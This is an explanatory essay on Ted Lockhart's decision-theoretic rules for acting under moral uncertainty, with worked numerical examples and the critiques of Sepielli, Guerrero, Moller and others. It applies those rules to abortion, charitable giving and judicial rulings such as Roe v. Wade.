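# Ted Lockhart on Moral Uncertainty, Abortion and Practical Ethics

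## Lockhart's question and his rule for acting under moral doubt

A woman ten weeks pregnant may know every medical fact about her pregnancy, and her own reasons for wanting to end it, and still not know whether an abortion would be wrong. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, describes a woman in much this position. After thinking hard about the question, she cannot tell whether the fetus has the same moral status as an infant. (A being has moral status if its interests or life matter morally for its own sake.) Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which means being unsure what is right or wrong even when one knows the relevant facts.

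In his book *Moral uncertainty and its consequences*, the philosopher Ted Lockhart (2000) asked what it is reasonable to do when one cannot be sure where one's duty lies. He contended that moral philosophy had neglected this problem, and he took his tools from decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. His question differs from whether abortion, or anything else, is wrong, so two people who will never agree about the fetus might still agree about how a doubtful person should act. According to Brian Weatherson's review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Lockhart hoped that ethicists could give good practical advice while the underlying disputes stayed open. On abortion, Lockhart concluded that in most cases doubt alone makes continuing the pregnancy the reasonable choice.

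### Doubt about facts and doubt about value

In *Moral uncertainty and human embryo experimentation* (1994), the philosopher Graham Oddie described cases that separate doubt about facts from moral doubt. In one case, a parent has a seriously ill child and three drugs. The first will certainly bring about a partial cure. Of the other two, one would cure the child completely and one would kill him, and the parent is only two-thirds confident which is which. The parent knows how bad the child's death would be, but not which drug would cause it. In another case, the patient is a pet monkey. One drug will save the monkey but leave it in some pain for life, and another will end its life painlessly. The owner knows exactly what each drug does, but not whether killing a monkey is more like killing a human infant or more like killing a cockroach.

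Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, uses the example of John Newton to show how someone with all the facts might still be badly wrong about morality. Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained a slave ship and later became an abolitionist. He was already religious when he worked in the slave trade, and he had long known of the cruelties he later cited against it. On Moller's reading, Newton discovered no new facts but came to see a moral significance in those he already knew. He was not in doubt as a captain, so his story is an example of moral error rather than moral uncertainty. But if someone can know all the facts and still be that wrong, a thoughtful person has some reason to doubt her own moral views.

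Philosophers measure such doubt by credence, a degree of belief that runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Oddie's monkey owner has a credence of 2/3 that the animal has the same moral status as an infant and 1/3 that it has the same moral status as a cockroach. An act is permissible if doing it is not wrong, and required if not doing it is wrong. A prudential reason comes from the agent's own interests. A woman who wants to finish her degree before she has a child has a prudential reason for an abortion, whether or not abortion is wrong.

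### Arguments from doubt before Lockhart

Catholic theologians argued about moral doubt in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

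Modern Church teaching on abortion takes the same cautious line. Section 13 of the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974) holds that even if there were doubt about whether the fetus is already a human person, "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk ...". An endnote adds that Catholic authors disagree about when the soul arrives, some putting it at the first instant and others no earlier than implantation. The Congregation leaves this dispute open because its verdict does not depend on the answer. Even if the soul's presence is only probable, anyone who takes the life accepts the risk of killing a man. Pope John Paul II's encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995) makes the point more strongly, stating that the "mere probability" that a human person is involved is enough to justify an absolute prohibition on killing an embryo.

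Both documents treat what the fetus is as uncertain and the wrongness of killing an innocent person as settled. Moller finds this approach unpromising because learning that the fetus is a human being would not immediately show that killing it is wrong. Some philosophers deny that being human is enough for full moral rights, and others hold that abortion is sometimes permissible even if the fetus has such rights. This objection does not weaken the argument for a believer who shares the Church's principle about killing, but anyone else would have to be unsure about the principle as well as about the fetus.

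Philosophers came back to the subject in the 1970s and 1980s. A footnote in *Abortion and Moral Risk* lists Arthur Kuflik's essay on morality and compromise (1979) and Raymond Pfeiffer's article *Abortion policy and the argument from uncertainty* (1985). As the title indicates, Pfeiffer treated the matter as a question of policy, whereas Lockhart would start from the individual who has to decide.

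Oddie's chapter comes closest to Lockhart in method. It puts the embryo's uncertain moral weight into a calculation. Let g be the value of what an experiment on embryos would yield, l the badness of a lethal experiment on a person who has not consented, and p one's credence that an embryo has the moral weight of a person. Holding off has a value of 0. Going ahead has an expected value of g − pl, so it is justified only if g is greater than pl. At a credence of one half, g must be more than half of l. Suppose someone with that credence accepts lethal embryo experiments in return for a guaranteed cure for leukaemia. If a cure for AIDS would be worth as much again, the same person is committed to accepting lethal experiments on unwilling human beings in return for both cures. The problem remains at lower credences. At 1/10, if a good justifies the experiment on embryos, a good ten times as great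 would justify the experiment on persons.

Oddie then drops the assumption that an embryo counts either fully or not at all. Its weight can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expected value of that weight replaces p. For someone with no idea where the weight lies, the expected value is one half, so the result does not change.

This differs from the papal argument in substance as well as notation. John Paul II does not ask anyone to weigh the probability against the good that might come of the act. Oddie multiplies the probability by the stakes, so a small enough chance can make no difference to the decision. In a note, he remarks that there may be a very remote chance that potatoes have the moral weight of persons, but that this should not stop anyone from eating chips.

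### The rule and Lockhart's grounds for it

Lockhart's first main rule, which he labelled PR2, covers doubt about moral principles as well as doubt about the fetus. As Guerrero quotes it, citing pages 26–28 of the book, a person in a situation of moral uncertainty "should (rationally) choose some action that has the maximum probability of being morally right". "Some" allows for ties, and "rationally" makes PR2 a standard of reasonable choice, which an act can meet and still be morally wrong.

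Weatherson reads "right" here as "permissible" and illustrates the rule with a choice of dinner, though Lockhart does not discuss vegetarianism. Suppose a diner is 90 per cent sure that eating sirloin is permissible and certain that eating tofu curry is. Under PR2 she should order the curry, and this would still be so if she were 99 per cent sure about the sirloin. When one option is certainly permissible, PR2 rules out any option she is less than certain about, however small her doubt and however much she would prefer the steak.

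Her preference doesn't count because Lockhart asks his readers to suppose that moral norms are the only norms that matter (page 22, in Moller's citation). This excludes prudential reasons, so the agent's only remaining aim is to act rightly. PR2 then looks close to common sense, since a person with a single aim and no certain way of achieving it does well to choose the way most likely to succeed. Moller rejects the assumption, and a reader who also rejects it can accept the rest of Lockhart's case and still deny that breaking PR2 is irrational.

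Lockhart's positive support for the rule is an analogy with expected utility theory (page 27, again in Moller's citation). This is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. Each possible outcome O of an act A gets a number, its utility, and the theory ranks acts by the sum

EU(A) = Σ P(O given A) × U(O),

in which P is the probability of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works the sum for a case of Frank Jackson's, a near twin of Oddie's sick child. A doctor can prescribe drug A, which will partly relieve a skin complaint, or one of two others, B and C. Either B or C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot tell which. Let the perfect cure be worth 100, the partial cure 90 and the patient's death −100. Drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and drug A has 90. She should prescribe A.

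PR2 has the same form with simpler numbers. If every right act scores 1 and every wrong act scores 0, an act's expected score is its probability of being right. The analogy therefore supports PR2 as long as only rightness and wrongness count. Jackson's doctor example shows what can go wrong when something else counts too. Drug A is certain not to be the best treatment, so a rule of choosing the act most likely to be best would have her prescribe B or C.

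Someone who violates PR2 may still do the right thing. Lockhart compares people who act rightly against their own better judgement with gamblers who stake their life savings on a long shot and happen to win (page 34, cited by Weatherson). Winning does not make the bet sensible. Oddie had made the same distinction in the case of a parent who picks the drug that turns out to be the cure. The parent does what is objectively right but is still to blame, because on the parent's information there was a one in three chance of killing the child. Lockhart's comparison works only if a moral agent wants to do the right thing, whatever that may be, as a gambler wants the winnings. Weatherson denies that a good person needs this desire.

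### Degrees of rightness, unclear probabilities and courses of action

PR2 ignores how wrong an act might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses Gustafsson and Torpman's name for the rule, "My Favorite Option", objects that an act with a 51 per cent chance of being slightly wrong seems a better choice than one with a 49 per cent chance of being an atrocity, yet PR2 favours the second.

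Lockhart made three changes to his principle, and Weatherson sets them out. One of them meets this difficulty. Where rightness comes in degrees, the agent should maximise expected moral rightness, which is an act's degree of rightness under each moral view, weighted by her credence in that view and added up:

EMR(A) = C(T₁) × R₁(A) + C(T₂) × R₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × Rₙ(A).

Here C(T₁) is her credence in the first moral view, and R₁(A) is how right act A is if that view is true.

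Suppose a woman promised her late father that she would give his savings to his rowing club, but she knows that a clinic would do far more good with the money. She has a credence of 0.6 that the promise determines what she ought to do and 0.4 that the amount of good does. She can also divide the money between the two, and on each view, giving half to the right recipient is considerably better than giving it nothing.

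| Option | Rightness if the promise settles it (credence 0.6) | Rightness if the good done settles it (credence 0.4) | Probability of being fully right | Expected moral rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the club | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| All to the clinic | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Half to each | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.74 |

If only a fully right act counts as right, she should give all the money to the club under PR2. To maximize expected rightness, she should instead divide the money, even though this is the only option certain to fall short of fully right. Dividing is like drug A in the doctor's case. With these figures, it is best for any credence in the promise between about 0.22 and 0.73, and outside that range she should follow whichever view she finds more likely. The table also puts both views on one scale, with 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst, which Lockhart defended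 with his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories.

Another change deals with people who cannot say what their credences are. In Weatherson's first version, the agent should choose the act that most probably maximises expected rightness. In the second, more general version, she should choose the act with the highest expected value of expected rightness. The two versions can disagree. Suppose the daughter thinks it 40 per cent likely that her credence in the promise is 0.6, and 60 per cent likely that it is 0.8. If it is 0.8, giving everything to the club has a higher expected rightness than dividing the money, by 0.80 to 0.72, so the first version favours the club. But averaged over both possibilities, dividing the money scores 0.728 and giving it all to the club scores 0.72, so the second version favours dividing it. Weatherson thinks this is the most questionable of the three changes,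 and doubts that any of them affects the central philosophical issues.

Lockhart also moved the test from single acts to whole courses of action. Suppose the father's money arrives in two equal payments, neither of which the daughter can divide, and she judges each payment separately. Sending a payment to the club scores 0.6 and sending it to the clinic scores 0.4, so she sends both to the club, which is the option that scores 0.60. If she had compared courses of action, she would have sent one payment to each, which scores 0.74.

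The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gustafsson and Torpman with a further problem for PR2, which concerns sequences of choices. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among three moral views. One ranks the options X, Y, Z from best to worst, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. Two of the three views favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X. If she faces these choices one pair at a time, and each swap involves a small loss according to all three views, she can follow PR2 at every step and go from X to Z to Y and back to X. She then has the option she started with but has incurred three small losses, and all three views rank this course below keeping X from the start.

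## How Lockhart applied the rule to abortion and other cases

Abortion is the first case study in Lockhart's book. His argument does not depend on settling what the fetus is or what rights a woman has over her body. It depends on how confident she is that each of her two options would be right. Reconstructed from Weatherson's summary, it goes as follows:

1. A person who is unsure what morality requires should choose an act with the highest probability of being morally right.
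2. A woman considering an abortion usually has some doubt about whether it would be right.
3. In most cases she can be almost certain that continuing the pregnancy would be right.
4. So in most cases continuing has the higher probability of being right, and it is the reasonable choice.

Lockhart concludes that in the "vast majority of situations" in which people decide whether to have abortions, not having one is "the reasonable choice of action" (p. 52, quoted in MacAskill 2019, *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*). He reasons that a person who cares only about acting rightly has no good reason "to accept an avoidable moral risk" (p. 4, quoted in Cox 2023, *The Uncertain Judge*). As with PR2 in general, the verdict is about reasonable choice, so a woman who ends her pregnancy despite her doubts may still have done nothing wrong.

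The second premise can apply even to someone who has studied the arguments against abortion and rejected them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion* explains that she may have made a mistake in her reasoning. Suppose she relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's story in which a music society kidnaps you and connects your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay attached for nine months. Thomson judged that you may disconnect yourself even though he has a right to life, so a fetus's right to life would not be enough to make abortion wrong. A critic replies that a woman who chose to have sex is responsible for the fetus's dependence on her. Thomson's defenders answer that even if you had known about the kidnappers' plan and gone out anyway, with bodyguards, surely you could still disconnect yourself. A woman might find this convincing and still be only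 80 per cent sure that it is correct, which leaves enough doubt for Lockhart's purposes.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 that aborting would be wrong and 0.01 that continuing the pregnancy would be wrong. (These don't have to add up to 1, because both options may be permissible.) Her chance of acting rightly is 0.80 if she has the abortion and 0.99 if she continues, so under PR2 she should continue. The table adds two variations. All the figures are illustrative and not Lockhart's.

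| Situation | Credence that aborting is wrong | Credence that continuing is wrong | Chance that aborting is right | Chance that continuing is right | Choice under PR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pregnancy | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 | Continue |
| Very slight doubt about abortion | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Continue |
| Grave fetal condition | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Abort |

The second row shows that even slight doubt about abortion can be enough for the argument. A woman who is 98 per cent sure that abortion is permissible should still continue the pregnancy if she is 99 per cent sure that continuing is permissible. But if she were 99.5 per cent sure about abortion, she should have one. Only the order of the two credences matters, so even a tiny doubt about continuing can decide the case if her doubt about abortion is smaller.

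The last row is based on Weatherson's exception for cases of extreme fetal deformity. A woman might fear that her child would live briefly and in constant pain, and that bringing about such a life would be wrong. If her credence that continuing the pregnancy is wrong rises to 0.3, the rule favors abortion instead. The diagnosis might also lower her credence that abortion is wrong, which would widen the gap between the two options.

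The third premise also faces a more general challenge. In *Abortion and Moral Safety*, Greenwell disagrees with Catholic theologians who hold that, when one does not know whether the fetus is a person, the only morally safe course is to assume that it is and not abort. He argues that other courses can be safe too, and that this one has a rather low probability of being correct at all. A reader who agreed with him would start from a figure well below 0.99 for continuing the pregnancy.

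### Equal stakes for every theory

PR2 treats an act as either right or wrong. Lockhart's amended rule, to maximise expected moral rightness, allows degrees of rightness, but it needs a common scale for different moral theories. Suppose that on one theory abortion is as bad as killing an infant, and on another it is slightly better than continuing an unplanned pregnancy, because the woman owes it to her family to finish her training. Neither theory includes a figure for how serious its wrongs are compared with the other's.

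Lockhart's solution was the equity principle. In any choice, it treats the best options under different theories as equally right and the worst as equally wrong. If the best score is 1 and the worst is 0, each theory's scores range from 0 to 1, however much its supporters think is at stake.

Lockhart placed his chapter on abortion before the one on degrees of rightness. The following example illustrates how the two fit together, but the calculation is not his. A woman has a credence of 0.2 in theory A, on which abortion is seriously wrong, and 0.8 in theory B. On theory A, aborting has a degree of rightness of 0 and continuing the pregnancy has a degree of 1. The result then depends on the degrees of rightness the two options have on theory B.

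| Theory B's ranking | Expected rightness of aborting | Expected rightness of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between the two | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Aborting slightly better | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 |

An indifferent theory has no worst option to set at 0, so both options count as fully right under theory B in the first row. Any other shared score would give the same ranking, since it would add the same amount to both sides. In that row she should continue, because continuing is better under theory A and no worse under theory B. In the second row, abortion is slightly better under theory B, but the rule scores that slight difference as the full distance from 0 to 1. Continuing therefore goes from 0.2 ahead to 0.6 behind, although her moral outlook has barely changed.

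PR2 could give the opposite answer in the second row. If theory B treats continuing as slightly worse than aborting but still permissible, she can be certain that continuing is permissible and only 80 per cent sure that aborting is, so under PR2 she should continue. Lockhart's amendment to handle degrees of rightness can therefore overturn the conclusion he reached without it.

The equity principle also removes the idea that many people find most persuasive in arguments from moral risk, that one mistake would be much worse than the other. Suppose the two theories did share a scale, on which abortion has a badness of 100 if theory A is true and continuing has a badness of 1 if theory B is true. The expected badness of aborting is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and that of continuing is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The woman would have to be about 99 per cent confident in theory B before abortion had the lower expected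 badness. Under the equity principle, both the 100 and the 1 become 1. A choice between two options then depends only on how much credence she has in theories that favour each one.

Guerrero considers how the appeal to stakes would apply to a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance that a fetus has the moral status of a person. If killing a person is bad enough, ordinary reasons for an abortion, such as its importance for her plans and happiness, could never outweigh the risk of doing so, though a threat to her health perhaps could. Guerrero rejects this way of weighing reasons, partly because of what it implies about abortion. If the theories were given equal ranges, the same woman would face a tie, provided that she gave the other half of her credence to a theory on which abortion is the better option.

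### Sepielli's objections

The main dispute is whether the stakes should be ignored in this way. In *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli (2006) finds it implausible to treat theories equally when they have different amounts of rightness at stake in a situation. His objection is to the principle itself, so it applies well beyond abortion. If a woman thinks that abortion may be as bad as killing an infant and that continuing the pregnancy may at worst be a minor failing, the equity principle requires her to ignore her view about which mistake would be worse.

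*Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (Sepielli 2013) makes four objections. One is that the ranking of two acts wrongly comes to depend on what else the agent could do. For example, the woman with the slight preference for abortion could also carry the pregnancy to term and abandon the newborn, though she would never consider it. When this option is included, it scores 0 on theory A, the same as abortion. On theory B it is far worse than anything else, so it scores 0 and continuing the pregnancy rises from 0 to, say, 0.95. The expected rightness of aborting is still 0.8, but that of continuing is now 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96. She should now continue, because of an added option that both theories rank last or equal last.

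Sepielli also objects that the principle can assign inconsistent moral values, as the same example shows. Continuing the pregnancy scores 0 on theory B in one list of options and 0.95 in the other, although neither the pregnancy nor the theory has changed. If the scores are meant to measure how right an act is, they cannot both be correct.

He also objects that the principle can lead to a dominated course of action, meaning that another available course is better whichever theory is true. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among three theories and must decide separately whether to perform each of three acts. The figures show the gain or loss from each act under each theory, compared with not acting.

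| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | +1 | +1 | −10 |
| Second act | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| Third act | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| All three acts | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Each act is favoured by two of the three theories. When the theories have equal ranges, the size of the loss on the third theory makes no difference, so each act scores 2/3 and refraining scores 1/3. She performs all three, and the result is 8 worse on every theory than if she had done nothing.

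Lockhart can answer this example with his test of whole courses of action. Among all the combinations open to her, each theory's best course is worth +2 and its worst −10. Doing nothing is the best combination overall, scoring 10/12 (about 0.83) on every theory, while performing all three acts scores 2/12 (about 0.17). But she can make this comparison only if she knows in advance which decisions are coming, and people facing a moral choice often do not.

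Sepielli's remaining objection is that the principle is arbitrary, with no good justification for equalising theories in this way. One could just as well fix the average score that each theory gives to the available options. Equal ranges do, however, prevent a theory from controlling a person's decisions merely because it assigns enormous importance to certain acts. Without them, someone with a credence of one in a thousand in a theory on which contraception is a million times worse than murder would have to arrange her life around that theory. But equal ranges also prevent her from giving extra weight to a high-stakes theory when she finds those stakes credible.

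A replacement has been hard to find. Sepielli considers a version that equalises theories over all conceivable situations instead of within each choice, and finds serious flaws in it too. Some philosophers doubt that stakes can be compared across moral theories at all. Cox notes that John Broome has called the problem "devastating".

### Giving to the poor and keeping a patient's secret

Lockhart's fifth chapter is titled "Shall I Act Supererogatorily?" An act is supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond what duty requires, as many people think a large gift to famine relief does. Peter Singer has long argued that we should give much more than we do. Most people who disagree with him would still accept that giving is permissible, and they may feel some doubt about spending the money on themselves. Weatherson points out that this doubt seems enough to favour the donation under Lockhart's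 rule, just as a slight doubt about the sirloin was enough to favour the curry.

Lockhart denied that his rule need be so demanding. Weatherson reports that Lockhart observes, on page 109, that some people find it likely enough that large gifts are very bad, because our obligations to ourselves and to those closest to us are so strong. For them, the rule does not favour such gifts. Suppose a father has a credence of 0.3 in Singer's view and 0.7 in a view that puts his family first, and he can give a large sum, a modest sum or nothing. These options score 1, 0.3 and 0 for rightness on Singer's view, and 0, 1 and 0.9 on the other. Their expected rightness is therefore 0.30, 0.79 and 0.63, so under the rule he should make the modest gift. Lockhart's reply will not help someone who is sure that a large gift would be permissible.

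A pregnant woman could make the same reply, though Lockhart accepted what his rule implies about abortion. She too may have strong obligations to herself and to the children she already has. If her credence that continuing the pregnancy would violate them is 0.25, and she has no other doubts about continuing, then continuing has a 0.75 chance of being right, which is below the 0.80 for abortion in the first example. How often this happens and whether Lockhart's claim about the vast majority of situations is true both depend on what women considering abortions believe.

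*Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* also discusses both abortion and charitable giving, as well as vegetarianism. It argues from disagreement about these issues that one option's moral status is often more doubtful than the other's. Its conclusion is about what is morally permissible, so it is stronger than Lockhart's claim about what is reasonable.

Lockhart's sixth chapter is about confidentiality, which Weatherson lists among the case studies as patient confidentiality. Unlike in the ordinary abortion case, there may be no option that is almost certainly permissible. A doctor who learns that a patient is endangering someone else might do wrong either by telling or by staying silent. Under PR2 she would have to estimate how likely each choice is to be wrong, and could not simply choose the cautious option.

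### *Roe v. Wade* and the uncertain judge

In the seventh chapter, Lockhart turned from the pregnant woman's decision to those of the courts. He gave a "decision-theoretic reconstruction" of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion. (The Court overruled it in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.) According to Cox, Lockhart went through the case issue by issue (pp. 133–140).

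Judging a case issue by issue can give a different result from judging it as a whole. Suppose a law is invalid only if the Constitution protects a certain right and the state's interest is too weak to override it. A judge has a credence of 0.7 in each claim and treats them as independent. If she decides each issue separately, she accepts both claims and strikes down the law. But her credence that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so if she considers the ruling as a whole, she should uphold the law. Cox leaves open whether the right unit is a single issue, a whole decision with its reasons, or a longer series of decisions, though she uses the whole decision for simplicity.

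Cox thinks that moral philosophers who apply their theories to law, including Lockhart, gloss over difficulties specific to law. Earlier decisions bind a judge, and her own decisions and the reasons she gives for them will bind later courts, whereas a woman deciding about her own pregnancy doesn't set a precedent.

Judges have doubts of the kind that interested Lockhart. Cox notes that in *Dobbs*, Chief Justice John Roberts complained that both the majority and the dissent showed "a relentless freedom from doubt on the legal issue". He was not sure that the Constitution required the same treatment for a ban on abortion from conception as for a ban after fifteen weeks. Cox asks what a judge should do when she knows the facts and the law but is unsure which theory of judging is correct. He rejects the answer that she should follow the theory she finds most probable, because theories of judging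 disagree about how much is at stake in a case as well as about who should win. Choosing the wrong one of two options that both fit existing law closely may be a small error on a theory concerned only with fit, but a very serious one on a theory that gives great weight to justice.

She illustrates the point with *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against racial segregation in public schools. She adapts expected utility theory to show how judges could rationally depart from their preferred theory to reach that result without abandoning the theory. She does not endorse the method as a full solution, because it requires the same comparisons between theories that cause problems in ethics.

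Lockhart's equity principle would supply those comparisons, but it would defeat her argument in a simple choice between two rulings. Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.6 in a theory concerned with legal fit and 0.4 in a theory concerned with justice, and the two favour opposite rulings. If the wrong ruling means a loss of 1 on the first theory and 10 on the second, following the first has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and following the second has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. She should therefore follow the second theory, even though she finds it less likely. If the equity principle gives the theories equal ranges, either error means a loss of 1, the expected losses become 0.4 and 0.6, and she should follow the first theory, which she finds more likely.

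## Guerrero and Moller on moral risk and caution

Under Lockhart's rule, a woman who is 98 per cent sure that abortion is permissible may still have to continue her pregnancy, however heavy the burden on her. Guerrero and Moller also think that moral doubt should affect what people do, but neither defends so strict a rule. Guerrero defends a principle that applies only when someone kills in real doubt and without a weighty moral reason. Moller treats moral risk as one reason among several, which a woman's own interests can outweigh.

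### Douglas and the pig

Guerrero came to the subject through a dispute about blame. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen hold that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance itself. Guerrero's counterexample is Douglas, who wants to kill a pig for dinner. Douglas wonders whether the pig has enough moral status to make this wrong, and he would spare it if he knew it did. He thinks hard but cannot answer the question. He could eat other food that he would enjoy and knows to be permissible, but he likes the taste of pork, so he kills the pig.

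Guerrero stipulates that pigs do have this status. Douglas made a reasonable effort to find out, so he is not to blame for his ignorance. He is still to blame for the killing, in Guerrero's view, because he knew that it might be seriously wrong and had no good reason to take the chance. The principle he breaks is "Don't Know, Don't Kill", which has four components:

1. **Epistemic state:** the person knows that there is something she does not know.
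2. **Fact:** what she does not know is whether a particular living organism has significant moral status.
3. **Action:** she kills the organism or has it killed.
4. **Justification:** she is not to blame if she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to do it.

Guerrero uses "compels" loosely. A person is compelled if she takes herself to have a decisive moral reason to act, all things considered. He does not require her to weigh expected values, partly because people seldom have the figures to do so. Saving one of her twenty cars would not be important enough to compel her.

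She must also have made a reasonable effort to judge what is important, and Guerrero thinks morality requires more effort when the stakes are higher. Suppose Jack and Jill each want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he only needs to knock and shout. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she should search every room.

The principle concerns blame and leaves open whether the act was objectively wrong. If pigs turned out to have no significant moral status, Douglas would still be to blame, just as Jill would be if she demolished the house without searching it and it happened to be empty. Guerrero argues that several moral theories would support this. A virtuous person, for instance, does not take needless risks with something that may matter morally. He also imagines extraterrestrials to whom we seem much as pigs seem to us. If they were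 unsure of our moral status, we would think they ought to follow the principle.

PR2 gives the same verdict on Douglas, since leaving the pig alone is more likely to be right. Guerrero describes PR2 as the stronger and more general principle, and thinks it arguably entails his own. He prefers his own because it captures more clearly what drives our intuitions in these cases and avoids some results of PR2 that he finds mistaken. It also does not require people to estimate how likely each moral theory is to be true. Under PR2, a good reason for killing matters only if it changes how likely each option is to be right. Guerrero's principle instead removes the blame from anyone who reasonably believes they have a decisive moral reason to kill, even if they remain deeply unsure about the organism's status.

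### The woman ten weeks pregnant

Guerrero designed his abortion case to match Douglas's. A pregnant woman cannot tell whether her fetus has the moral status of an infant. If she gave birth, she would give the child up for adoption. She finds pregnancy mildly inconvenient, though she enjoys parts of it, and she reasonably has no fears for her long-term health. The pregnancy resulted from consensual sex, and the man will support whatever she decides. She does not believe that anything of substantial moral significance compels her to have an abortion, but she has one. Guerrero thinks it plausible that she is blameworthy.

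He also thinks that most women who have abortions differ from her because they are not uncertain about the fetus's moral status, or because they reasonably believe that something morally important compels them, or both. Such reasons include the effect of a child on their life and happiness, the difficulty of raising it, the burdens of pregnancy and birth, and the stigma they would face. Guerrero concludes that the principle condemns only a clear minority of abortions. It counts more heavily against eating meat, where usually only the pleasure of taste is at stake.

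Guerrero's test for compulsion makes this conclusion less secure. A woman who has an abortion to finish her training may think it permissible without thinking it morally required. Guerrero says he finds it hard to think of a case in which killing an organism of unknown status is permissible but not required. His own example is a choice between killing such an organism and killing an infant, where one must clearly spare the infant. But many defenders of abortion would say that an ordinary abortion is permissible but not required, since the woman may choose either way. Guerrero softens the test by letting prudential reasons count where morality allows it. Without that allowance, the principle might condemn far more abortions than he supposes.

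### Trees, bacteria and driving

An obvious objection is that the principle condemns too much. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that trees have no significant moral status. Because she knows she isn't certain, the principle seems to make her blameworthy whenever she has a tree cut down without a compelling reason. The same would apply to someone with similar doubts about bacteria.

Guerrero suggests one could limit the principle to people whose confidence is below, say, 80 per cent. This would exempt the woman who is nearly sure about trees. It would also exempt a woman who is 85 per cent sure that her fetus lacks significant moral status, though under PR2 she should usually continue the pregnancy. But it would not exempt someone deeply unsure about bacteria.

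Guerrero mostly accepts the result for that person. If she thinks trees might matter and is certain that plastic does not, she should take the plastic bag at the checkout. If she takes paper for no good reason, she ignores a moral reason she believes she has, which is a failing even if everyone else is right to think that trees don't matter. When she needs antibiotics, however, her health is a substantial moral reason to take them, so taking them does not violate the principle. If she thought her own health counted for nothing, Guerrero doubts that she would be rational enough for us to blame her at all.

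He defends "Don't Know, Don't Drive" in a similar way, arguing that disliking the bus is a poor excuse for driving if someone is unsure whether her driving will contribute to a catastrophe for future people.

On this account, two people can do the same thing for the same reason, yet only the more scrupulous one breaks the principle. The other may still be to blame. Guerrero holds that someone who never asks whether a morally serious act is permissible is usually to blame for her ignorance.

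### Doubt about the deprivation argument

Guerrero's principle concerns doubt about what moral status an organism has. Moller adds doubt about the moral and metaphysical principles people use to decide whether killing it is wrong. His main example is the deprivation argument, which he takes more or less from the philosopher Don Marquis:

1. Killing someone is normally wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future.
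2. Killing a fetus deprives it of a comparable future.
3. So killing a fetus is deeply wrong.

One objection is that the fetus has no such future to lose. On psychological theories of personal identity, a person continues to exist through connections such as memories and intentions. A fetus has few or none of these connections to the later child, so on these theories the child's life is not the fetus's own future. According to animalism, a rival theory, each of us is a human organism. If animalism is true, the fetus is probably the same being as the later child, and abortion deprives it of that child's future. A woman could know everything about fetal development and still accept the wrong theory.

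Thomson's violinist story supports another objection, that depriving the fetus of a future is permissible because a woman need not keep it alive with her body. Moller replies with a case adapted from the philosopher Peter Unger. You have put your life's savings into a Persian carpet. In the middle of nowhere, you meet a stranger who will bleed to death unless he can use it to stanch his wound. Most people think you must let him ruin it. Moller suggests that they see you and the stranger as facing one emergency, whereas the violinist's illness seems to be his own separate problem. A woman would have to decide which case is more like pregnancy, and whether this way of grouping people matters morally, before she could rely on Thomson's story.

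Moller claims only that questions such as whether the deprivation argument succeeds are easy to get wrong. He does not claim that the argument does succeed, or that a woman should change her mind because other people accept it. He compares her to a husband who risks everything on a company's shares after a complicated analysis. The husband may be right to trust his forecast, but he should admit that it has a real chance of being wrong.

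The size of the chance depends on how many good objections she has. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of each of these two objections, and their chances of failing are independent. The deprivation argument succeeds only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Other arguments against abortion would add to the risk, and Moller notes that a full discussion would have to include them.

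### Frank's committee and Sally's child

A chance of error does not by itself show that anyone should act differently. The philosopher Simon May, writing about political compromise, called this kind of doubt "normatively inert", meaning that it gives no reason to change one's position unless someone shows the position is wrong. Moller replies with two examples.

In Moller's example, Frank, the dean of a medical school, can pursue an important research project under plan A or plan B. The only difference he can see is that A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are convinced that B is permissible, but four believe A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank has no time to study the question and no reason to distrust the four. He chooses A. Moller thinks Frank has given too little weight to the risk of wrongdoing, even though most of his advisers think A is permissible.

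PR2 also favours plan B. It would still favour B if B ended Frank's career, whereas Moller would count that loss against B.

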